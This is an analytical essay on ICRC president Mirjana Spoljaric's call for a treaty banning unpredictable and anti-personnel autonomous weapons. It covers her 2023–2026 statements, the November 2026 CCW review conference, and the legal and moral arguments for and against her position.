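# Mirjana Spoljaric Egger's case against letting machines decide whom to kill in war

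## Who Spoljaric is and what she asks governments to do

Mirjana Spoljaric Egger is a Swiss diplomat who has been president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) since October 2022. She is the first woman to hold the post. She joined the Swiss foreign ministry in 2000 and served at Switzerland's mission to the United Nations in New York. She then advised the head of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in Amman, and later ran the foreign ministry's UN division in Bern. From 2018 until she moved to the ICRC, she was an assistant secretary-general at the UN Development Programme, in charge of its work in Europe and Central Asia. Her public statements appear under the shorter name Mirjana Spoljaric.

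The ICRC is a private organisation in Geneva, founded in 1863, whose role is set out in the Geneva Conventions. Its delegates visit prisoners of war, carry messages between enemies and press both sides to respect international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought. IHL consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary rules. Only states can make this law, and ICRC delegates need the consent of warring governments to reach prisons and front lines, so an ICRC president mostly asks those governments to obey rules they have already accepted. Sometimes a president asks for new law. In 1994 Cornelio Sommaruga, then president, called for a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and states signed one three years later. Spoljaric is also asking for new law, in the form of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

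### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Peter Maurer, Spoljaric's predecessor, explained how these weapons work in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech he gave while in office. After a person switches the weapon on, it fires when its sensors register a match with a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The user therefore never chooses the specific target and may not know exactly where or when the strike will happen.

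The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video and picks what to hit, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon, however far away the pilot sits. Decision-support systems also fall outside the definition, because they analyse data and suggest targets or actions to a person who formally makes the decision, though people dispute how much that formality is worth. The same drone is an autonomous weapon if it patrols a road and strikes any lorry that fits a profile, but not if a pilot picks out one particular lorry and the software only follows it, because then a human has chosen the target. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets it in a crude way.

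IHL applies to all of these weapons, as it does to rifles. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may fire on an army lorry but not on the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Demolishing an occupied block of flats to kill one lookout on the roof would break this rule. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A crew about to bomb a bridge has to hold off if a crowded passenger train pulls onto it. IHL also protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight, through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

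Maurer illustrated the problem by imagining a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they have a similar shape to military transport vehicles. The weapon then strikes buses over a wide area, and its user cannot switch it off.

### Two bans and a set of limits

Spoljaric wants states to negotiate a legally binding instrument that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The fullest version of this proposal to carry her name is the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, an appeal she issued jointly with the secretary-general, António Guterres, in October 2023.

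One ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do will struggle to judge whether using it is lawful. Guterres and Spoljaric gave the example of weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Taken literally, this example would rule out any autonomous weapon that a trained neural network controls, however well the network had done in tests, whereas the ICRC's general category depends on what the user can foresee.

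The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to apply force directly to people. The argument for this ban is largely moral, and the 2023 appeal calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

For all other autonomous weapons, Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to limit where, when and for how long armed forces use them, the types of target they strike and the scale of force. They also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, and to step in and deactivate them in time.

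She is not asking governments to ban all autonomous weapons, although headlines about "killer robots" can suggest that she is. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, stressed this to reporters in August 2026, according to the AFP news report *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026). Under the proposal, a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles could stay in service.

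The 2023 text would prohibit "Machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement", a loose wording that, read alone, also covers an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank with its crew inside. The ICRC's own wording is narrower. In its 2024 statement to government experts, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks*, the organisation asked states to prohibit weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", and Maurer had named tanks among the objects that a lawful autonomous weapon might attack. The proposed ban therefore depends on what the weapon aims at, and soldiers inside a tank could still die in an attack that no human had individually chosen.

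Spoljaric inherited these demands from the ICRC, and she and Guterres added a joint campaign with a deadline. The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree limits on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2022), and it adopted the present demands in 2021 under her predecessor, Maurer. His speech that year contains both bans and four kinds of limit on other autonomous weapons, covering types of target; duration, area and scale; situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present; and how humans and machines interact. Maurer said that new rules should clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and also add to it, partly to meet ethical concerns. He pointed out that states had acted early before, banning exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers more than a century later. He left the decision with governments and welcomed political declarations and guidance as complements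 to a treaty.

### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

The record consists of speeches, statements and the two texts she issued with Guterres.

- **26 April 2023, Luxembourg.** Spoljaric (2023), in *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*, described the risks of unconstrained use in armed conflict as "stark".
- **October 2023.** She and Guterres issued their first joint appeal.
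- **Spring 2024, Vienna.** At a conference that the Austrian government organised, she spoke about allegations that armies were already using autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2024) published the text.
- **2024, Singapore.** She took her case to an audience in Asia.
- **12 May 2025, UN consultations.** Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, widened the subject beyond the battlefield. She raised the use of autonomous weapons by police and their spread to armed groups, and said that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context".
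- **25 August 2026.** She and Guterres renewed their appeal.
- **12 November 2026.** The organisation published a statement by her, *States must act to ensure the future of warfare* (2026), whose full title warns governments against leaving war to machines.
- **24 November 2026, UN Security Council.** Spoljaric (2026), in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, addressed an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change.

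The two joint appeals ask for the same treaty but differ considerably in their details. The 2026 appeal, which the ICRC published, describes the fundamental concerns as unchanged.

| | Maurer, 2021 | Joint appeal, October 2023 | Joint appeal, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban, with machine learning as the example | No separate mention |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | A "moral red line", now "dangerously close" |
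| Other autonomous weapons | Four kinds of limit | Limits on place, time, target and force; human supervision | "Restrictions", with no list |
| Timetable | Urgent, no date | Conclude negotiations by 2026 | Begin negotiations now |

The biggest change was to the timetable. In 2023 Spoljaric and Guterres wanted a finished agreement by 2026, but in August 2026 they were asking states to start negotiating. They also settled on a venue. In May 2025 Spoljaric had urged delegates to find a way into negotiations at the UN, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "and in other settings". States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and by August 2026 she and Guterres were calling its November review conference "the clearest path available". They also gave more space to accountability than in 2023, warning that responsibility for errors and breaches will become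 harder to establish. They wrote less about the bans, probably because the experts' draft had progressed and not because they had retreated, since Gisel repeated the call for both bans to reporters the same day.

### Evidence of use

Armed forces began using autonomous weapons long ago, although "dangerously close" implies that nobody has yet crossed the line. Maurer noted in 2021 that militaries already used them in limited circumstances, usually far from civilians and against very specific targets such as missiles heading for a warship. UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* records Gisel saying in August 2026 that such weapons "already exist". He also told reporters that armies were now using them in broader environments and that this raised the risk to civilians.

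It is much less clear whether fully autonomous weapons have been used against people. Larson reported in August 2026 that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of such weapons to target humans directly. Three months later, activists said that forces in conflict zones had deployed drones able to strike targets independently, in "some select instances" but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that campaigners say testing or use has occurred in Ukraine and Gaza.

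*Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a 2021 opinion article in Common Dreams, cited a UN report on Libya to suggest that autonomous weapons may have killed people for the first time in 2020. The UN investigators had described drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not record any death caused by such a drone acting on its own. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council about the use of autonomous munitions in regional clashes. "Autonomous munitions" could mean several things, including weapons that fly themselves to a target a person has picked.

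These accounts conflict less than they seem to. AFP's wording covers only attacks that are confirmed, fully autonomous and aimed directly at humans, while the activists' claim concerns drones that can strike "targets", which may be vehicles. Confirmation is also difficult because many drones can fly either under a pilot's control or on their own, and wreckage will rarely show which mode the operator had chosen. In Vienna, Spoljaric called the reports "difficult to verify definitively" but thought they showed disturbing trends. On present evidence, autonomous weapons have attacked objects, and it is plausible but unproven that they have attacked people.

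### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. Its review conference meets once every five years. For the session that opened on 16 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to launch negotiations on a new protocol, the CCW's name for a binding agreement on a particular weapon. The ICRC believed the groundwork was ready, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commended the experts' draft elements for capturing much of what states already agreed on. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed the push.

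Russia did most to stop it. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda and talked informally all week to get round the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico, whose reporting Stanciuc summarises, that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Some opposing governments hold that existing law is enough. Even the European supporters of regulation were divided. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding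 protocol.

At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. The treaty's supporters had wanted the word "negotiate" instead of "elaborate". Rauf said that Russia insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which removed from the mandate the structure Spoljaric had asked for. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the eventual rules could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

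The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules, which before the talks it had wanted within a year. States that share its aim could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as a group of governments did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Rauf thinks this depends on whether the next two years produce anything meaningful and whether the governments that want a treaty are willing to proceed without those that do not.

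## Whether an unpredictable weapon can obey the laws of war

Spoljaric doubts that armies can always use autonomous weapons lawfully under existing treaties, and this doubt supports the case for a new one. IHL binds commanders and soldiers, and Additional Protocol I addresses several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In her Luxembourg speech of April 2023, *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict are stark*, Spoljaric said that these people must anticipate and limit an attack's effects. They have to do this before the attack, because weighing the harm to civilians afterwards does not protect them. But an autonomous weapon's own sensors trigger it, perhaps hours after activation, so its user may not know what, where or when it will strike, and may therefore be unable to make the judgement that the law requires.

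A year later, Spoljaric (2024) asked in her Vienna speech, *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, how users can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm if they do not know exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike.

Users of an unpredictable weapon can sometimes comply with the laws of war, because proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, and people can form sound expectations without knowing every detail. A navy that releases a weapon against submarines in an empty stretch of ocean cannot know which submarine will trigger it, but it can be fairly sure that no civilians will die. Artillery crews also face some uncertainty, since somebody may walk into the target area while the shell is in the air. But the crew chose the target a minute earlier, while an autonomous weapon may search a whole district all afternoon. Spoljaric said only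 that this unpredictability "can make it difficult" for users to comply, and her argument supports that claim but not a stronger one.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the ICRC published in October 2025, treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, since by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. At that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, users can do this only if they tightly limit the targets, the area and the time. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it began only when the sensors triggered the strike, the user might be asleep when its lawfulness had to be judged.

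### Loitering munitions and landmines

Spoljaric's example in Luxembourg was the loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area before striking a target below. She understood that human operators still chose the target for most of these weapons, but that some militaries and manufacturers intended to let them strike autonomously. She said many remote-controlled weapons could be made autonomous with "just a software update or a change in doctrine". The example isolates her concern because the airframe, explosive and accuracy of the dive could stay the same, and the army would lose only the person watching a lorry who might notice children climbing out of it.

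She also compared autonomous weapons to anti-personnel landmines. Whoever lays a mine does not choose who will set it off or when. She thinks autonomous weapons could be worse in one respect, since a mine stays where soldiers buried it, but the user of a mobile weapon may not know where it will strike.

Spoljaric's proposal has much the same structure as the international law on mines. In 1907 governments agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1996 they adopted rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long mines could stay active. A year later most states decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal.

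The comparison with landmines is weaker on what triggers the weapon and how long it stays active. A pressure mine explodes under a soldier, a farmer or a goat, and may do so decades after the war. An autonomous weapon can combine several sensors, ignore anything that does not resemble a tank and shut itself off after an hour. Much of the harm from landmines came from their crude trigger and long life, and engineers can improve on both. Mines are also a poor illustration of unpredictable software, because the soldier who lays one knows exactly how it works, but not who will set it off. So the comparison supports her limits on area and duration, and to some extent her ban on weapons that target people, but it does not support a ban on machine learning.

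### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, as the law requires, depends in large part on how long a target stays lawful. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in six hours. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only things like tanks, warships and military radars. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon tuned to the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that targets converted utility trucks may well hit civilians fleeing in similar ones.

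A person's legal status can change faster than a lorry's. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain is still protected, but one who does so to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one lifting a rifle to shoot. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that sending swarms that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

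The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably read such context, but it gives no test results for this, and better software could prove it wrong. Its legal argument is stronger because it would apply even if a machine could recognise surrender. The person who activated the weapon hours earlier made no judgement about the man now raising his hands, and the ICRC holds that IHL requires a human to make one. Someone who thinks the law governs only whom the weapon hits would reject that reading, and this disagreement underlies much of the wider dispute.

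Whether a strike is proportionate depends on the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage, and both can change after a weapon is released. Suppose a commander releases a weapon at noon to find and attack tanks for six hours. At one o'clock a tank stands alone in a field. At three it is beside a crowded market, and by five the front has moved and destroying it would gain the attacker much less. A strike might be proportionate at one and unlawful at three, but the commander had to decide at noon. In cities the commander also has to consider indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to critical civilian infrastructure.

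States also disagree about whether to measure military advantage strike by strike or across a whole attack. The ICRC accepts assessing strikes together when they serve one aim, as when loitering weapons attack an air-defence system's radars during a planned raid. It would assess unrelated strikes separately.

The precautionary duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch, and instructions issued in advance do not fulfil it. Anyone who uses a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for human intervention has given up the chance to stop the attack. The ICRC argues that the law may require the attacker to choose another weapon if one is feasible to use and would allow a warning or a last look. All the ICRC's examples count against autonomous weapons, but the same rule could favour them. A commander who has to pick the means that spares the most civilians might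 have to choose an autonomous weapon that can wait for a street to empty over a shell that cannot.

### Software that "writes itself"

The arguments so far would apply even to a weapon whose code was written entirely by hand. In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric made a further claim about machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself".

Engineers building a conventional program to spot tanks write rules for what a tank looks like. In machine learning, they write a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then train it by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and running a procedure that changes the values slightly whenever the answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the program labels most of the pictures correctly, although nobody typed in what a tank looks like. In that sense the software does write itself, but people still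 choose the pictures, the labels, the measure of success and when to stop.

Engineers usually freeze the values when training ends. From then on, the same sensor reading gives the same answer every time, unless the designers have built in randomness, as they do in many chatbots. Some systems keep learning in use, so a weapon may behave differently in an attack than it did when inspectors tested it. The ICRC's position paper warns of a weapon whose functioning changes after an attack has begun. The 2023 phrase describes such a weapon well but a frozen one badly. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper, distinguished more carefully between systems and reserved its sharpest warning for "non-deterministic AI".

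Even software that no longer changes can surprise its user. A neural network is called opaque because engineers can inspect every value in it and still not know why it labelled a particular lorry a tank. They find out how it behaves by testing it, and the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. A network that learned from summer photographs may fail in snow. It may also have learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as mud that happened to surround every tank in the training pictures. An enemy will disguise vehicles and send false signals to cause such failures.

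In *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) describe how gaps in the data could harm civilians. Developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status although migrant workers use them heavily, or treat groups of armed men as targets in places where people carry rifles to hunt. If the training data contain few wheelchair users, a system that checks a target area for civilians may fail to detect them, and the attacker will then underestimate the harm to civilians. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, think it nearly impossible to remove all such bias. They recommend more representative data and limits on the use of autonomous weapons. They give attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians as an example of low-risk use.

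Opacity matters less if the user can still predict what the weapon will do, which is all the foreseeability argument strictly requires. The ICRC also wants users to be able to understand and explain a weapon's effects, and considers using a weapon without that ability "tantamount to blind firing". Its best support is a comparison with guided bombs. A pilot who knows that a bomb follows a laser also knows that smoke may stop it from working, and can decide not to use it in smoke. The user of an opaque classifier gets little warning of which conditions will make it fail.

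Guterres and Spoljaric were therefore right that nobody writes the decisive rules by hand and that good test results may not hold on a battlefield. But "fundamentally" goes too far. A frozen network that looks for warships in waters where its makers have tested it may be more predictable than a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint, who may in turn be more predictable than a hand-coded weapon used in a city. The position paper says only that machine-learning weapons are "likely" to be unpredictable. Spoljaric chose a better word in Vienna, where she objected to "opaque" algorithms.

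### An invented example

Suppose a classifier scans everyone in a town of 10 fighters and 990 civilians. If it flags 99% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians, it will flag an average of 9.9 fighters and 49.5 civilians, so five out of six flags will be wrong. Most flags are wrong because civilians so outnumber fighters that even 5% of the civilians is more people than 99% of the fighters.

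All the figures below are invented. Now suppose that soldiers catch fighters as often as the machine does but wrongly flag 10% of civilians. If they examine everyone, they flag 99 civilians, twice as many as the machine. The machine does better on these figures, but the result changes with the circumstances.

| Who does the flagging | People examined | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
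|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10 fighters, 990 civilians | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Soldiers | 10 fighters, 990 civilians | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| Soldiers who reach a fifth of the town | 2 fighters, 198 civilians | 2 | 19.8 | 9% |
| Classifier at a front line | 500 fighters, 500 civilians | 495 | 25 | 95% |

Soldiers who can examine only a fifth of the town flag fewer than half as many civilians as the classifier does, even though their error rate is worse. They also find fewer fighters, and statistics can't determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. At the front line, the same classifier is right 19 times out of 20. Whether anyone could lawfully rely on it depends on where and when they switch it on, which supports Spoljaric's limits on place and time more than a ban on the software.

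Neither soldiers nor a machine could lawfully fire on a flag alone, either. Additional Protocol I requires soldiers in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and a flag with a one-in-six chance of being right leaves plenty of doubt. Soldiers can check again by walking closer, shouting a warning or waiting. If that second check wrongly confirmed only a tenth of the 99 civilians they had flagged, about 10 would remain in danger, compared with 49.5 if an autonomous weapon struck everyone it flagged. A machine could also check again, but if it used the same software, it would tend to repeat its mistakes, and so would every other copy of that weapon in the army. The error rates don't account for any of this, and they may no longer be accurate if the fighters change their clothes.

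### The case that existing law is enough

Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument because they say existing laws suffice, Reuters (2026) reported in March. American delegates explained their reasoning in the United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the CCW's experts. IHL already applies to these weapons, and the delegates thought it would be useful to agree on what it requires. Existing law has long banned indiscriminate killing and holds commanders accountable, so a weapon that cannot comply with it is already illegal.

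States party to Additional Protocol I must also review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), another statement to the experts, recommends that developers consult lawyers regularly and that lawyers review a weapon again whenever engineers modify it. It argues that reviews help secure a weapon's humanitarian benefits as well as reduce its risks. The draft text of the CCW's governmental experts (2025) also calls for reviews, with special attention to modifications that affect how a weapon identifies and engages targets.

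The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it wants. But a reviewer assesses a weapon for its normal or expected use and cannot judge a particular attack that a commander later plans. A weapon that kept learning would need a new review every time its targeting behaviour changed, and no lawyer could review a change in the middle of an attack. Each government also reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law.

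Spoljaric's main reply, which she gave in Luxembourg, is that states hold "differing views" about which limits follow from existing rules, and that new law would bring clarity. States did disagree at the CCW talks in March 2026. Over 70 supported a binding standard of human control or judgement, while the United States has consistently opposed any fixed threshold, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that wants a treaty, reported that the United States would not accept the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

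The United States has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement. A State Department spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that treaty talks amid "such fundamental divergences in our understandings and purposes" were likely to fail. The spokesperson said states should first clarify how existing law restricts these weapons, building on a proposal from the United States and five allies, and only then develop a formal treaty.

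This argument has some merit. A treaty clarifies the law most easily when governments already agree and only need to write the agreement down. These governments partly want different things, so a text they could all sign might remain ambiguous, and the countries with the strongest armies might not sign a clearer one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report sympathetic to the treaty's supporters, describes how the November talks ran into this problem. Delegates produced a heavily qualified sentence under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

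Some supporters of a treaty think that clarifying existing law would achieve too little. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that most of the draft prohibitions "largely reiterate" existing IHL. Spoljaric has never relied on clarity alone, and in Luxembourg she also wanted to strengthen legal protections and respond to ethical concerns. Parts of the ICRC's proposal would plainly be new law. For example, soldiers may now attack a hotel while it houses enemy troops, but the ICRC would forbid them to use an autonomous weapon to do so.

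Her reply therefore refutes the claim that existing law already gives everyone the same answer, but it does not show that the holdouts would accept a clearer answer. A treaty without them could still have some effect. In Vienna, Spoljaric pointed out that states had adopted seven IHL treaties in three decades, and that these had influenced government policies and arms makers even though not every state ratified them.

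### The case that machines may spare more civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known version of this case in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion and revenge, none of which affect a robot, and that a robot can hold fire until it is surer of its target because it need not protect itself. He thought robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that refusing to use them would then lead to more civilian deaths. He has also supported a moratorium until the technology meets that standard.

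States could agree on every word of IHL and still not know whether a machine or an infantry platoon would kill fewer people in a given town. The ICRC has responded to the claim that machines are more precise by pointing to today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, which have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about sellers' promises, but it compares whole wars, in which the damage depends heavily on what commanders choose to bomb and how often, even when their weapons are precise.

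Guterres and Spoljaric gave a better reply in 2023, though only in one sentence. They argued that leaders may go to war more readily if they believe autonomous weapons reduce the risk to troops and civilians. A weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each attack would not reduce the total if armies then attacked twice as often.

Arkin's claim was a forecast about robots that did not yet exist, and neither side has the evidence to settle it. That would take a count of wrongful strikes by soldiers and by machines in the same streets, against an enemy trying to fool both. If the machine made fewer wrongful strikes in such a trial, and the trial also showed that its users could foresee how it would behave there, Spoljaric's foreseeability argument would give no reason to forbid it. Her objection to machines that target people would then have to rest on moral grounds.

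## Moral agency, dignity and machines that target people

Spoljaric has made her moral case a few sentences at a time. In Luxembourg in 2023, she asked whether the world should tolerate life and death decisions being "reduced to machine calculations". In Vienna a year later, she called ceding such decisions to sensors and software "a dehumanizing process that undermines our shared humanity". In May 2025, she told diplomats that room for humanity was already hard to find in modern war. "Handing human agency to machines will only make it harder", she said. She and Guterres have twice called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line.

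She does not defend these claims at length, but others have. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) grew out of a two-day meeting with independent experts. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote a 2013 UN report on lethal robots. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may delegate a decision to kill to an automated process. Their reasoning fits her words closely, but she may not accept all of it.

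### Who weighs the life

Moral agency is the capacity to understand moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for the act. Most adults have it. The ICRC (2021), in its position paper on its proposed bans, says that weapons and software do not, however sophisticated. Heyns thought that a human being must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. If a machine decides instead, he thought, the result is a "vacuum of moral responsibility". When he presented his findings to the Human Rights Council, he said that "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

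Suppose a commander sends out a drone at noon to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley until dusk, and at four o'clock it kills a man. The commander had thought about riflemen in general but never about him, and the drone only registered a match. As the ICRC puts it, such a death has a causal explanation, because the man fitted the profile, but perhaps there is no reason why he should have died in those circumstances.

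Few people would dispute that today's weapons lack moral agency, although this is less obvious than it was in 2013 because software can now write a competent essay on whether to fire. The argument also makes the more contentious assumption that people have a duty to consider the particular people they kill, and that the commander's decision at noon does not fulfil it. If there is such a duty, it protects soldiers as fully as civilians. Heyns asked whether anyone may use these weapons against any person, "including enemy fighters".

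Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, complained that this is a principle "one either accepts or does not". Asaro answered that IHL already contains it. The rules on when a civilian becomes a lawful target, for example, call for judgements about intention and cause that he thinks only a person can make, and the law requires combatants to deliberate, not just to reach the right result. This shows that the drafters had human soldiers in mind, but all soldiers were human in 1949, so it is weak evidence that the drafters would have refused to let machines decide.

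A harder problem is that soldiers have long killed people they never looked at. A gunner shelling a wood ten kilometres away does not know who is in it, and a crew bombing a barracks at night does not consider each person asleep inside. A duty to consider each victim would seem to rule out much of modern warfare. The ICRC replies that the gunner and the bomber crew still chose a specific target. Even a long-range cruise missile is sent to a target that a person picked, to arrive when that person intended. Someone decided that this attack was worth the deaths it would cause, while the user of an autonomous weapon decided only that attacks of a certain kind would be worth the deaths they caused.

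That reply is a good one, but it replaces a duty to consider each person with a weaker duty to consider each attack. Asaro's own formula, a considered human decision "regarding those lives in each and every use of force", could describe either duty. An officer who watches enemy soldiers enter a trench and then releases a weapon that searches only that trench for ten minutes has considered the attack about as carefully as anyone directing artillery does. The weaker duty therefore supports tight limits on time and area at least as well as it supports a ban.

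Defenders of autonomous weapons can also point out that a person still chose to activate the weapon. Heyns (2017) accepted that humans remain "in the wider decision-making loop". The ICRC replies that the person's reasons for activating the weapon must also connect directly to the consequences of the particular attack. A general who orders troops to shoot armed men in the valley also sets a policy, but each soldier must then decide whether to shoot the man in front of them, and can refuse. Nobody makes that second decision when the drone attacks. The ICRC admits that it hasn't settled how closely the reasons and consequences must be connected, so the argument does not by itself establish how much autonomy is too much.

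Pope Leo XIV gave this argument a religious form in May 2026. His first encyclical, a letter of Catholic teaching, called for AI to be "disarmed" and warned that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified (Owuamanam, 2026, *The machines must not choose who dies*). Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, thinks that ending a life requires a conscience. He writes that whoever authorised the machine "is never made to look the killing in the eye", though the same is true of a bomber crew.

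### Dignity and its critics

Heyns also objected on behalf of the people targeted. If machines choose whom to shoot, he told a UN meeting in 2016, people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC, which quotes him, explains the underlying idea that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die, and that this includes how someone or something made the decision. The software acts on a heat signature, a shape and perhaps a way of walking, without registering that they belong to a person.

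The dignity argument counts against autonomous weapons in particular only if a process can wrong a person without leaving them worse off. Being matched to a profile must also be more degrading than being shot at by human soldiers, who often fire at a uniform or a silhouette. The ICRC applies the argument both to the combatants a weapon targets and to civilians put at risk by an attack on a lawful target. It fits combatants better, because the profile describes them.

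Some critics of the dignity argument also oppose autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban and agrees that these weapons can offend against dignity. But she points out that other weapons can too, and argues that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone because the word has so many meanings. She also gives a detailed account of the argument's sharpest critic, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher.

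Birnbacher treats human dignity as a short list of minimum rights that belong to individuals, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He objects to "inflationary" uses of the term that extend it to the whole human species or to anything immoral. On his account, handing the decision to kill to a machine does not in itself demean the victim. He does think autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread of something they can neither predict nor understand, much as torture does through mental pain. But people living under remotely piloted drones may feel the same dread, so the problem isn't specific to autonomous weapons. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though conscripts may not have had that choice.

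In a 2016 essay, *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz noted that people in war already die in undignified ways at the hands of other people, and questioned whether machines make this worse. A civilian burned to death in a strike is no better off because a pilot ordered it rather than software triggering it.

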